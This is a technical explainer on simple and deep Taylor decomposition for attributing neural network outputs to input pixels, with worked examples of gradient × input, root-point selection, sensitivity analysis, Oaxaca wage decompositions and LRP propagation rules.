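# Simple and deep Taylor decomposition: attributing a neural network's output to its inputs

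## Attributing a network's output to its inputs

Taylor decomposition explains an artificial neural network's output by attribution, which means giving each input variable a score for how much it contributed to that output. For example, it can divide a network's score for the class "boat" among the pixels of a photograph. Simple Taylor decomposition obtains the pixel scores from one linear approximation of the whole network. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) introduced deep Taylor decomposition, which makes a separate approximation for each neuron and redistributes the output score backward, layer by layer, to the pixels.

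The main practical reason to attribute a network's output to its inputs is to check whether the network relies on the right features. A medical classifier may predict "healthy" because of an image-quality artefact that happened to accompany healthy patients in the training data, and testing its accuracy on similar data will not reveal the problem. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) argue in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* that an explanation in terms of the input variables can expose such a classifier before it does harm.

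### Networks, scores and heatmaps

A feed-forward network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron takes the values, or activations, of the neurons in the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. In a ReLU network this function is max(0, z), which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones alone. Neuron k therefore has the activation

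aₖ = max(0, Σⱼ aⱼwⱼₖ + bₖ),

where j runs over the neurons below, wⱼₖ is the weight from j to k, and bₖ is the bias. Training adjusts the weights and biases. Attribution comes afterwards and leaves them as they are.

A classifier has one output neuron for each class. Each neuron's value is the score, or logit, of its class, and a final step, the softmax, converts all the scores into probabilities. The function f that attribution methods explain is usually the logit of one class, and the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines it this way.

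Explaining the raw score can give a different result from explaining the log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the class and the probability of all the others combined). Samek and colleagues explained the class "passenger car" for a picture containing a passenger car and a locomotive. Both vehicles received positive credit when they explained the raw score, but the locomotive counted against the class when they explained the log-odds. Raw scores can be high for several classes at once, so a heatmap of a raw score may not distinguish one class from another. Confusingly, Samek and colleagues use the word "logit" only for the log-odds.

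A heatmap displays the scores as an image of the same shape as the input. Each pixel's colour shows its score, commonly red if the pixel raises the output and blue if it lowers it. A colour image has three values per pixel, so researchers usually add the three scores to get one score per pixel.

### The first-order Taylor expansion

The gradient of f at an input x is the list of partial derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ, one for each input variable. Each gives the rate at which the output changes as that variable increases while the others stay fixed. For a neural network, a single backward pass computes all of them.

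Taylor's theorem uses the gradient to approximate f near a reference point x̃:

f(x) = f(x̃) + Σᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x̃) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) + ε.

The term f(x̃) is the output at the reference. Each term in the sum belongs to a single input variable and multiplies the difference between that variable and its reference value by the slope of f in that direction at the reference. The remainder ε is the error of the linear approximation. It shrinks faster than the distance between x and x̃ as x approaches x̃, but the theorem alone does not bound its size at any particular distance.

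For a smooth function, the remainder begins with the second-order terms, ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ(x̃) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)(xⱼ − x̃ⱼ). Most of these involve two variables, and there is no obvious way to credit them to either one, so Montavon and colleagues drop them and keep only the first-order terms as contributions. They also choose x̃ to be a root point, where f(x̃) = 0, so that the first term of the expansion accounts for none of the output.

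Attribution is easiest to see in a linear model, where the Taylor expansion has no remainder. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) models the capital that two investments produce in ten years as C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. Investing $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second produces $115,000. With nothing invested the capital is zero, so the origin is a root point. The gradient is (1.05, 10) everywhere, so the expansion attributes $105,000 to the first investment and $10,000 to the second (the paper misprints the latter as $1,000). These add up to the total of $115,000.

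Few people would dispute that each input to a linear function without a constant term contributes its weight times its value. Samek and colleagues show that several methods with quite different motivations all return this product. One is occlusion, which sets an input to zero and records the drop in the output. Another is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among cooperating players. Adding a constant term makes the methods agree slightly less, because the constant belongs to no input.

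### Gradient × input

For a nonlinear network the natural imitation of weight times input is

Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x),

which goes by the name gradient × input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call it a reasonable starting point, because practitioners regularly inspect the products of coefficients and feature values in linear models. An input variable scores highly when it is present in the data and the output also responds to it.

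A small ReLU network illustrates the formula. It has two inputs, two hidden neurons h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), and the output f = h₁ + h₂. At the input (3, 1), the hidden activations are 4 and 2, and f is 6. Both neurons are active, so f equals 2x₁ around this point, the gradient is (2, 0), and gradient × input gives (6, 0). At the input (1, 3), the second neuron is off, so f is x₁ + x₂ = 4, the gradient is (1, 1), and the contributions are (1, 3). When both inputs are positive, the network is linear on either side of the line x₁ = x₂, with a different gradient on each side. A large ReLU network is also piecewise linear, but with many more pieces. Each connected set of inputs that share one gradient is called a linear region.

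In both cases the contributions add up to the output. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove that this holds for every ReLU network without biases. Multiplying the input of such a network by a positive number k multiplies every activation, and therefore the output, by k, so f(kx) = k·f(x). Differentiating both sides with respect to k and setting k = 1 gives Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ = f(x). Sarpong and Commey's statement that gradient × input adds up to the output only when f is linear is therefore too strict.

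The equality fails when the network has biases. If h₁ has a bias of −1, the output at (3, 1) falls to 5, but the gradient stays at (2, 0) and the contributions still sum to 6. The missing −1 is the bias's contribution. Srinivas and Fleuret show that, in general, f(x) equals the sum of the gradient × input terms plus the sum of each bias times the derivative of the output with respect to that bias. These bias terms can be substantial in practice. Srinivas and Fleuret found that the implicit biases in normalisation layers are often much larger than the explicit ones.

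A one-variable network from Sundararajan and colleagues shows how gradient × input can fail. The function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is constant from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient × input attributes nothing to x, even though raising x from 0 to 2 increases the output from 0 to 1.

### Sensitivity and attribution

The gradient alone shows how much the output would change if an input changed, while attribution here is about how much each input contributed to the output. In the investment example, the gradient is ten for the second investment and about one for the first, so an extra dollar would add far more to the output in the second. Yet the first investment contributed $105,000 of the $115,000. Ranking the investments by gradient therefore gives the opposite order from ranking them by contribution, and both rankings are correct. Ancona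 and colleagues call the first kind of ranking local attribution and the second global attribution.

Sensitivity analysis, an older technique, scores each input by its squared partial derivative. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, point out that these scores add up to the squared length of the gradient, not to f(x). In the investment example, the scores are about 1.1 and 100, so their sum is nowhere near the output of $115,000. For a network that detects cars, they write, sensitivity analysis can be used to answer "what makes this image more/less a car?" but not the more basic question, "what makes this image a car?" Sensitivity is still the right quantity to use when the goal is to change the output, for instance to construct an adversarial example (an input with a tiny change that causes a large error).

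Srinivas and Fleuret prove that, for piecewise-linear functions, one set of scores cannot in general both measure sensitivity and let us reconstruct the output. Within a linear region, the function has one weight per input and a constant term. A measure of sensitivity should stay fixed throughout the region, but a map with one fixed number per input cannot also encode the constant, which is needed to reconstruct the output.

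### Relevance, conservation and positivity

In the 2015 paper Montavon and colleagues set out what they want from a heatmap before they propose a method for making one. They consider a function f that is never negative and measures how much of some object the image contains, with f(x) = 0 meaning that the object is absent. To each pixel p they assign a relevance Rₚ(x), the share of f(x) that they credit to that pixel. They then define two properties:

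- Conservation: for every image x, the relevances add up to the output, Σₚ Rₚ(x) = f(x).
- Positivity: for every image x and every pixel p, Rₚ(x) ≥ 0.

In deep Taylor decomposition, a heatmap is called consistent if its pixel relevances sum to the network's output (conservation) and none of them are negative. When the output is zero, a consistent heatmap must therefore be zero at every pixel. Conservation alone would also allow large positive and negative relevances that cancel.

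Conservation is easy to accept, at least for a function with a natural zero, but positivity is a much stronger requirement. For example, the linear function 3x₁ − 2x₂ has an output of 4 at the input (2, 1). The uncontroversial attribution is 6 to the first input and −2 to the second, which violates positivity. Montavon and colleagues acknowledge that positivity amounts to assuming that no pixel is evidence against the detected object. Ancona and colleagues dispute this assumption for the tasks they studied. When they removed pixels with negative attributions from images of handwritten digits, the output rose, so those pixels had been lowering it. Negative contributions are also common outside image recognition. Samek and colleagues explain a network's prediction that a sample of concrete will be weak, and find that low cement content and young age lower the predicted strength, while a large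 amount of blast furnace slag partly makes up for them.

A heatmap can be both conservative and positive and still be useless, as Montavon and colleagues show with two examples. One spreads the output evenly over all d pixels, Rₚ(x) = f(x)/d. The other assigns all of f(x) to the first pixel and zero to the rest. Both are conservative and positive for every image and every network. They depend only on the network's output, so two classifiers with the same output would get the same heatmaps even if one responded only to the bottom right corner of the image and the other only to the centre.

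One could add further properties to exclude these two. Montavon and colleagues doubt that anyone can write down a complete list, and prefer to let a mathematical model, the Taylor expansion, fix the remaining choices. Those choices then depend on which root point is selected. Sarpong and Commey illustrate the general difficulty with f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), using integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference to the input. From the reference (0, 0), each variable receives ½. From (1, 0), the second variable receives everything. Both attributions add up to the output, but they compare the input with different references. A first-order Taylor expansion at (1, 0) also credits the second variable with everything, while at (0, 0) both partial derivatives are zero and the entire output ends up in the remainder.

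### The missing ground truth

The definitions leave much open, and there is usually no correct explanation to check a heatmap against. Photographs in a data set are labeled with what they contain, so a classifier's output can be checked against the labels. But to write down the correct explanations, as Samek and colleagues observe, an expert would already have to understand how the network arrives at its outputs.

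This makes it hard to identify the source of an error. Suppose a heatmap for a butterfly places much of its relevance on the leaf underneath. The attribution method may be at fault, or the network may really depend on leaves, in which case the heatmap is correct. Sundararajan and colleagues report that they could not think of an empirical test that distinguished the two possibilities. Human judgement doesn't help much either, because people tend to prefer heatmaps that match their own idea of what matters in the picture.

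A popular substitute is to delete the pixels with the highest scores and see how far the output falls. But an image with missing pixels may be unlike anything in the training data, and the output may fall for that reason alone. The result can also depend on how many pixels are deleted. Ancona and colleagues compared occlusion with integrated gradients on a handwritten zero. Deleting the pixels that occlusion ranked highest lowered the output faster at first, but after about 20 deletions the output was lower with integrated gradients.

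Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, cite a review that counted more than 400 metrics for judging explanations, which suggests that nobody has found the right one. They note that "ground truth" can mean either the features that determine the label in the world or the features that influence the model, including any it should not be using. An attribution method should identify the second kind. To test this, they propose artificial data built from separable parts, such as drawings of birds with removable wings, so that one can remove a part without damaging the rest of the image. The true importance of a part is then the drop in the model's output when that part is removed.

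This is probably the closest anyone has come to a ground truth, but it also depends on how importance is defined. For f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), removing either variable takes the output from 1 to 0. Each variable therefore has an importance of 1, and because the two add up to twice the output, no conservative attribution can reproduce them.

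## Simple Taylor decomposition, 1973 to 2015

### Wage gaps

Economists were splitting differences into one term per variable long before anyone did so for neural networks. The labour economist Ronald Oaxaca wanted to separate two sources of the gap between men's and women's earnings: differences in characteristics such as schooling, and differences in what the labour market pays for the same characteristics. Oaxaca (1973), in *Male-Female Wage Differentials in Urban Labor Markets*, fitted a linear regression for each sex and decomposed the difference between the two averages. Write m and w for the mean characteristics of men and women, and β and γ for the coefficients of the men's and the women's regression. The decomposition, which Bazen, Joutard and Magdalou (2016), in *An Oaxaca Decomposition for Nonlinear Models*, restate, is then

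β·m − γ·w = (β − γ)·w + β·(m − w).

The first term on the right is the unexplained part, which economists read as a measure of discrimination. The second is the explained part. For each characteristic, it contains the coefficient times the difference between the men's mean and the women's mean, so the women's mean serves as the reference point.

Suppose that men earn $10 an hour plus $2 for each year of experience, and women earn $8 plus $1.50. The average man has ten years of experience and the average woman six, so their average wages are $30 and $17, a gap of $13. With the men's coefficient, experience explains $2 × 4 = $8 of the gap and leaves $5 unexplained. With the women's coefficient, it explains $6 and leaves $7. The data don't determine which split is right, so choosing one requires an argument from outside the formula. Oaxaca (1977), in *The Persistence of Male-Female Earnings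 Differentials*, chose the men's coefficients, reasonably arguing that because the American equal-pay laws of the 1960s aimed to raise women's earnings and not to lower men's, a market without discrimination would probably pay everyone roughly as it then paid men.

Bazen and Joutard (2013), in *The Taylor Decomposition*, showed that Oaxaca's linear formula is a first-order Taylor expansion. This let them extend it to nonlinear models, such as the probit model for yes-or-no outcomes and the Weibull model for durations. The explained part is the difference between one function's values at two points, which the expansion approximates by partial derivatives times differences in characteristics. They also noted that a nonlinear model always leaves a remainder, unless one chooses the basis of the decomposition ad hoc.

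Three years later, Bazen and Joutard, working with Magdalou, found a way to make the decomposition exact. By the mean value theorem, the gradient at some point between the two means makes the first-order formula exact. That point is nearly impossible to find when there are many variables, so they average the gradient along the straight line between the means, which also gives an exact result. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed for neural networks in 2017, has the same form.

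### Images

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman brought the Taylor expansion to image recognition in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). To rank the pixels of a photograph by their influence on a class score, they approximated the score by a linear function w·I + b of the image I, where w is the gradient at the photograph itself. Their map shows the absolute value of w at each pixel, or the largest of the three absolute values in a colour image. It is a sensitivity map, with no root point and no multiplication of the gradient by anything, although Montavon and colleagues later described it as gradient times image. Simonyan and colleagues used the maps to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. Their error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, though they had not trained their network on the positions of objects.

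In July 2015, Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced the root point in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, as part of what they called a Taylor-type decomposition. Their classifier gives a positive output if it finds, say, a cat, and a negative one if it does not, so an output of zero is the state of greatest uncertainty. They wanted to know what each pixel contributes relative to that state, so they expanded f around a root point, where f is zero. They also wanted this point to be close to the image, to keep the remainder small.

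Bach and colleagues give two reasons for not using the gradient at the image itself. First, a function's value at a point has no direct relationship to its slope there. Second, the direction of steepest descent may lead to a local optimum where the model still classifies the image as a cat, rather than to a nearby root.

Montavon and colleagues adopted the formula later that year, but in their version f is never negative, and f = 0 means the object is absent. So the reference changed from an image on the classifier's decision boundary to an image without the object, and the two can be very different.

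### One term for each input

With a root point x̃, the term f(x̃) drops out of the Taylor expansion and leaves

f(x) = Σᵢ Rᵢ + ε, with Rᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ(x̃) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ).

An input variable receives relevance only if its value differs from its value at the root and the output responds to it at the root. Montavon and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a building among trees. An ideal root would be the same photograph with the building blurred out. The difference x − x̃ would contain only the building, so the trees and sky would receive no relevance, however strongly the network responded to them.

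The formula does not specify which root to use. The product f = x₁x₂ has an output of 6 at the input (2, 3). Its gradient is (x₂, x₁), and every point on either axis is a root.

- At the root (0, 3), the gradient is (3, 0) and the difference from the input is (2, 0). The relevances are (6, 0).
- At the root (2, 0), the gradient is (0, 2) and the difference is (0, 3). The relevances are (0, 6).
- At the origin, the gradient is (0, 0), so both relevances are zero.

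The first two expansions both conserve the output and assign no negative relevance, so these properties give no reason to prefer one over the other. Expansions at other roots do not conserve the output. At (0, 5), for example, the gradient is (5, 0), so the first variable receives 10, more than the output, and the remainder is −4. In general, the remainder for this function is (x₁ − x̃₁)(x₂ − x̃₂), which is zero only when the root shares a coordinate with the input.

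### The nearest root

An obvious way to settle the matter is to take the root closest to the input. Montavon and colleagues write this as a constrained minimisation:

minimise ‖ξ − x‖² over ξ, subject to f(ξ) = 0 and ξ ∈ 𝒳,

where 𝒳 is the set of permitted inputs, for instance all images with pixel values in the valid range.

For a smooth f with a nonzero gradient at the solution, and no limits on the inputs, the nearest root has a convenient property. The shortest path from x to the set of roots meets that set at a right angle, and so does the gradient. Therefore x − x̃ = λ∇f(x̃) for some number λ. If f(x) is positive, f must stay positive all along the path, since otherwise there would be a nearer root. It follows that f rises from x̃ towards x and that λ is positive. Putting this into the formula gives

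Rᵢ = λ · (∂f/∂xᵢ(x̃))²,

which is never negative. Nearest-root relevances thus satisfy positivity automatically, whatever the network has learned.

Positive relevances at the nearest root can be misleading. For the linear function 3x₁ − 2x₂ at (2, 1), where the output is 4, expansion at the origin gives relevances of (6, −2). Expansion at the nearest root, about (1.08, 1.62), gives about (2.77, 1.23). The second input now has positive relevance, although raising it lowers the output. The arithmetic is right, because x₂ is smaller at the input than at the root, and a smaller x₂ means a larger output. But a reader would probably conclude that the presence of x₂ increased the output.

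In the product example, the nearest root to (2, 3) is (0, 3), so the first variable gets all the credit only because it is smaller. At (2, 2) the two roots are equally near, and averaging over them, as Bach and colleagues suggest for ties, gives 2 to each variable. The first variable gets all the credit at (2, 2.01), and the second gets it all at (2.01, 2). Researchers later devised tests for this kind of jump.

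Simple Taylor decomposition also has difficulty with functions that are never negative, the kind Montavon and colleagues consider. Any root of such a function is a minimum. If the function is smooth and the root lies inside the input domain, the gradient there is zero, and so is every relevance. The function therefore has to be expanded at a point where it is slightly positive. In their experiment with handwritten digits, Montavon and colleagues used the nearest point at which the output had fallen below a tenth of its original value, but a large part of the output still ended up in the remainder.

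### Sensitivity analysis as a limiting case

Sensitivity analysis, which scores inputs by their squared partial derivatives, is also a Taylor decomposition of a sort. Montavon and colleagues obtain it by expanding at a point only a tiny step δ downhill from the input, ξ = x − δ∇f(x). If f is linear over so short a distance, the gradient at ξ is the same as at x, and

f(x) = f(ξ) + δ · Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ)².

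The terms in the sum are the sensitivity scores times δ. They are all non-negative, but ξ is not a root, and almost the entire output remains in f(ξ), which is not attributed to any input. For 3x₁ − 2x₂ at (2, 1) and δ = 0.01, the inputs receive 0.09 and 0.04, leaving 3.87 of the output of 4 unexplained.

Lengthening the step to δ = 4/13 moves ξ to the nearest root and scales both scores up, to 2.77 and 1.23. For a linear function, sensitivity analysis and nearest-root Taylor decomposition therefore produce the same heatmap except for its brightness. Their patterns differ only when the gradient changes between the input and the root.

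### ReLU networks

ReLU networks without biases have a root that can be found without a search. The output of such a network is zero at the origin, but the gradient is generally undefined there because many linear regions meet. The 2017 tutorial by Montavon and colleagues, which introduced the name "simple Taylor decomposition", therefore expands at x̃ = εx, a point just off the origin on the line from the origin to the input.

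Scaling the input down to εx changes the sign of no neuron's sum, so the two points lie in the same linear region and have the same gradient. The relevances are

Rᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ(x) · (xᵢ − εxᵢ),

and the output at the expansion point is εf(x). As ε goes to zero, the expansion point becomes a root and the relevances become gradient × input. There is no remainder, because the function is linear along the whole ray.

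At the input (3, 1), the earlier two-neuron network has output 6 and gradient (2, 0). With ε = 0.01, the expansion point is (0.03, 0.01), where the output is 0.06. The first input receives 2 × (3 − 0.03) = 5.94, which approaches 6 as ε shrinks to 0.

Gradient × input is therefore simple Taylor decomposition with the all-zero input as the reference, so if zero stands for black, a black pixel can never receive any relevance. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2020) reports the same problem for integrated gradients, which mostly failed to highlight dark objects when the reference image was black.

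The construction fails when a neuron has a bias. For example, the neuron f = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 1) outputs 3 at (3, 2), where its gradient is (2, −1). Gradient × input gives (6, −2), which adds up to 4 rather than 3 because it ignores the bias of −1. Expanding at a point near the origin on the ray through (3, 2) doesn't help either. The output at t·(3, 2) is max(0, 4t − 1), which is zero for every t up to ¼, so the gradient just off the origin is zero and the expansion attributes nothing to either input.

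The edge of the region where the neuron is active still has usable roots, provided one takes the gradient from the active side, because the slope jumps from zero to its full value at the edge. One root lies on the ray, at t = ¼. The root nearest the input is 0.6 gradient lengths downhill from it.

| Expansion point | Relevance of x₁ | Relevance of x₂ | Sum (output: 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input itself, with gradient × input | 6 | −2 | 4 |
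| Just off the origin | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.75, 0.5), on the ray to the origin | 4.5 | −1.5 | 3 |
| (1.8, 2.6), the nearest root | 2.4 | 0.6 | 3 |

Two of the four add up correctly, and those two disagree about whether the second input helped or hurt.

### Faults in deep networks

Searching for a root takes a lot of computation because each step of the minimisation needs the output and gradient of the whole network. The problem is also generally not convex, so the search may end at a root that is not the nearest or find none. To reduce the computation, Bach and colleagues suggest searching along the lines from x to other images for which the classifier's output has the opposite sign. If f is continuous, each line must cross a root between x and the other image. One can then keep the root with the smallest remainder or average over several, but these roots may be far from x.

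Research on adversarial examples deals with nearly the same problem, since the smallest change that flips a classifier's decision leads to the nearest point on its decision boundary. The algorithm in *DeepFool* (2015) replaces f by its linear approximation at the current point, moves to the nearest root of that approximation, and repeats until the decision changes. One step is enough for a linear classifier. For other classifiers the result is approximate. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) points out that the algorithm stops at the first misclassified point, which may lie some way beyond the boundary.

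Even when the search finds a root, the result can be worse than finding none. According to the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), the DeepFool experiments showed that almost all test images lie very close to the decision boundaries of common image classifiers. The nearest root of a photograph of a building is therefore more likely to be the same photograph with faint noise added than a photograph without the building. Samek and colleagues attribute this partly to noisy gradients and partly to the number of inputs. An image for the network VGG-16 has 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels. If the output changes by 0.1 per unit of each pixel's value, then shifting every pixel by 0.002 in the direction that lowers the output reduces it by about 10.

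The two requirements for a good root therefore conflict. The Taylor approximation is accurate only near the input, but the root must be far enough away that the object is gone. With an adversarial root, the difference x − x̃ is the noise pattern, and the heatmap shows which pixels to alter to change the network's output. That may be worth knowing, but it does not explain why the network detected a building.

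Moving the root further from the input makes the remainder larger. In a ReLU network the remainder is zero if the input and the root lie in the same linear region (or on its edge, with the gradient taken from inside), but Samek and colleagues doubt that such a root exists for most deep networks. Some neurons respond to only a few images and others to very many, so the output is a sum of narrow and broad effects, and no single gradient captures both. The method discards whatever the first-order terms miss.

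The gradient is also unreliable. In deep ReLU networks it can resemble white noise from one point to the next, an effect called shattered gradients. In the worst case, the number of places where it jumps grows exponentially with depth. Samek and colleagues fed VGG-16 consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell. The score for "barbell" changed smoothly, but its gradient changed much faster. Since simple Taylor decomposition uses the gradient at a single point, two almost identical frames can get quite different heatmaps.

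### SmoothTaylor

Goh and colleagues tried to repair the method by averaging. Their method, SmoothTaylor, doesn't search for a root. It adds random Gaussian noise to the input to get many points z, computes (xᵢ − zᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ(z) at each, and takes the mean. The noise has to be strong enough to spread the points over many linear regions, so that fluctuations in the gradient cancel, but weak enough for the Taylor approximation to hold.

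A test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs compared SmoothTaylor with integrated gradients. It replaced the highest-scoring patches of each image with random values and measured the area under the curve of the falling class score (lower is better). On DenseNet121, integrated gradients scored 23.6 with a black reference image and 21.4 when averaged over 20 random references. SmoothTaylor scored 21.1 at its best fixed noise levels, and its maps were visibly smoother. With noise that was far too weak or too strong, its score rose to about 23.5. Choosing the noise level separately for each image lowered the score to 19.6, but the procedure chose the level that minimised this same area, so some of the improvement came from the selection itself.

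SmoothTaylor improves only slightly on the better version of integrated gradients, and it no longer divides the output among the pixels, as expanding around a root was meant to do. Its expansion points are not roots, because Goh and colleagues want the output at z to be close to the output at x. The relevances therefore add up to roughly zero instead of f(x). For a linear function, each relevance approaches zero as the number of points grows, because it averages a fixed weight times noise that is positive as often as negative. SmoothTaylor may still rank pixels usefully in a nonlinear network, where Goh and colleagues rank them by absolute value.

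## Deep Taylor decomposition of a single layer, 2015 to 2017

### One expansion per neuron

Simple Taylor decomposition works poorly on deep networks because their roots are hard to find and their gradients are erratic. These problems don't arise for a single ReLU neuron. Wherever the neuron is active, it is a linear function of its inputs, so its gradient is its list of weights and a root can be found with simple algebra. In 2015 Montavon and colleagues therefore split the problem into a separate Taylor expansion for each neuron.

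The procedure starts by giving the output neuron a relevance equal to the output. Now suppose that some neuron j has received the relevance Rⱼ, and that Rⱼ is a function of the values xᵢ that enter the neuron from below. Deep Taylor decomposition expands this function to first order at a root x̃⁽ʲ⁾, which it chooses for neuron j alone. The term that belongs to input i is

Rᵢ←ⱼ = ∂Rⱼ/∂xᵢ(x̃⁽ʲ⁾) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ⁽ʲ⁾),

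and this is the part of Rⱼ that neuron j passes down to i. Since i usually feeds several neurons in the layer above, its total relevance is the sum over all of them, Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rᵢ←ⱼ. Repeating the step layer by layer leads down to the pixels.

If each neuron passes down exactly as much relevance as it received, every layer holds the same total, and the pixel relevances sum to the output. In their 2017 tutorial, Montavon and colleagues compare this to an electric circuit, where conservation of current at every junction guarantees conservation between the two ends. Positivity carries over from layer to layer in the same way, so it is enough to prove conservation and positivity for a single neuron.

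Bach and colleagues had already proposed passing scores backward through a network in this way, a method they called layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Their rules for dividing a neuron's relevance among its inputs did well in tests, but they had chosen the rules mostly heuristically. Montavon and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on LRP, wanted to derive such rules from a Taylor expansion. They modeled their approach on backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training networks. Backpropagation can be described as computing the gradient of a function or as passing error signals from layer to layer, and the results are the same.

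### From the output to the hidden units

The derivation begins with a network that has one layer of ReLU neurons and an output that adds them up:

aⱼ = max(0, Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ), f = Σⱼ aⱼ, with bⱼ ≤ 0 for every j.

Each hidden neuron detects some feature of the input, and the output pools these detections into one score. The condition on the biases ensures the output is zero at the origin, so f has at least one root. However, *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) argues that the origin may still be useless for an expansion.

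The output's relevance is f, which as a function of the hidden activations is a plain sum. Its derivative with respect to each activation is 1, and its roots are the sets of activations that add up to zero. With two hidden neurons, (1, −1) would be such a set, but a ReLU neuron never has a negative activation. The only root that the hidden layer can actually produce is the one where every activation is zero. Expanding there gives

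Rⱼ = 1 · (aⱼ − 0) = aⱼ.

Each hidden neuron receives its own activation as relevance. There is no remainder, because a sum is linear, and the decomposition requires no choices. The result also agrees with a more direct idea of contribution, which is how much the output loses when a variable is switched off. When a function is a sum of terms that each depend on one variable, and each variable has an "off" value that makes its term zero, that loss is exactly the variable's term. Montavon and colleagues call this split into terms a natural decomposition and regard it as the obvious answer in the rare cases where it is available.

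### Searching for a root along a line

The step from a hidden neuron to the inputs does involve a choice. The relevance to divide is now

Rⱼ = max(0, Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ).

If the neuron is off, the input is already a root and there is nothing to pass down. If the neuron is on, the nearest roots in any direction lie on the boundary of its active region, which is a line for two inputs and a plane for three. The gradient equals the weight vector everywhere on the active side, so the expansion is exact. At the boundary, the derivation uses the gradient from the active side, as before. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2016) get the same effect in *Deep Taylor Decomposition of Neural Networks* by placing the root just inside the active region, where the output is nearly zero.

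With the gradient settled, the relevances depend only on which point of the boundary serves as the root. Montavon and colleagues find one by starting at the input and moving along a search direction v, so that x̃ = x + tv for some number t. Putting this into the equation of the boundary gives

Σᵢ (xᵢ + tvᵢ)wᵢⱼ + bⱼ = 0.

The terms without t add up to Rⱼ, so t = −Rⱼ / Σᵢ vᵢwᵢⱼ. The difference between input and root is then xᵢ − x̃ᵢ = vᵢRⱼ / Σᵢ′ vᵢ′wᵢ′ⱼ, and multiplying it by the weight yields the general rule

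Rᵢ←ⱼ = (vᵢwᵢⱼ / Σᵢ′ vᵢ′wᵢ′ⱼ) · Rⱼ.

Input i receives a fraction of Rⱼ. The fractions add up to 1 for any direction v that isn't parallel to the boundary, so relevance is conserved. If v is parallel to the boundary, the denominator is zero and the line never reaches a root. The length of v cancels out. The bias affects only Rⱼ, so it scales all the parts equally.

Positivity is harder to get, because the products vᵢwᵢⱼ must not have opposite signs for different inputs i. If the neuron's pre-activation increases along v, each component vᵢ must be zero or have the same sign as wᵢⱼ.

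### Three rules and the origin

The neuron max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) illustrates how much the attributions depend on the search direction. Its weight vector is (2, −1), and its boundary is the line x₂ = 2x₁. At the input (3, 2), its output is 4.

With v = x, the simplest direction, the root lies on the segment from the input to the origin. This segment always contains a root, because a neuron with a non-positive bias outputs zero at the origin. The result is the z-rule, which Bach and colleagues had proposed as part of LRP, and which divides relevance in proportion to the products xᵢwᵢⱼ. In the example, v is (3, 2) and Σᵢ vᵢwᵢ is 6 − 2 = 4, so t = −1 and the root is the origin. The relevances are (6, −2), which are conservative but not positive.

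Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016) prove in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors on the interpretation of neural networks* that applying the z-rule at every layer of a ReLU network gives the same result as the older method, gradient × input, if each bias is treated as an extra input with its own relevance. Expanding neuron by neuron therefore changes the heatmap only if the roots differ from those of the z-rule.

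**The w²-rule** is for inputs that can take any real value. It uses the nearest root, which lies in the direction of steepest descent, so the search direction is the weight vector, v = wⱼ. The general rule becomes

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (wᵢⱼ² / Σᵢ′ wᵢ′ⱼ²) · Rⱼ.

In the example, Σᵢ vᵢwᵢ is 4 + 1 = 5. The root is (3, 2) − ⅘ · (2, −1) = (1.4, 2.8), and the relevances are ⅘ and ⅕ of the output, or 3.2 and 0.8.

For a single neuron, this rule is the same as simple Taylor decomposition at the nearest root. The fractions ⅘ and ⅕ depend only on the weights, not on the input. In the 2016 summary, Montavon and colleagues describe the rule as sensitivity times saliency, meaning squared weights scaled by how strongly the neuron responds. Older measures of variable importance used the absolute weights in much the same way, but they ranked the variables once for the whole network, whereas this rule's ranking can change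 from image to image because different hidden neurons are active.

Because the w²-rule splits a neuron's output in fixed fractions, it can give credit to an input of zero. For example, the neuron max(0, x₁ + x₂) outputs 3 at (3, 0), and the rule assigns 1.5 to each input. The root is (1.5, −1.5), which is impossible if the inputs are activations of ReLU neurons, since those cannot be negative.

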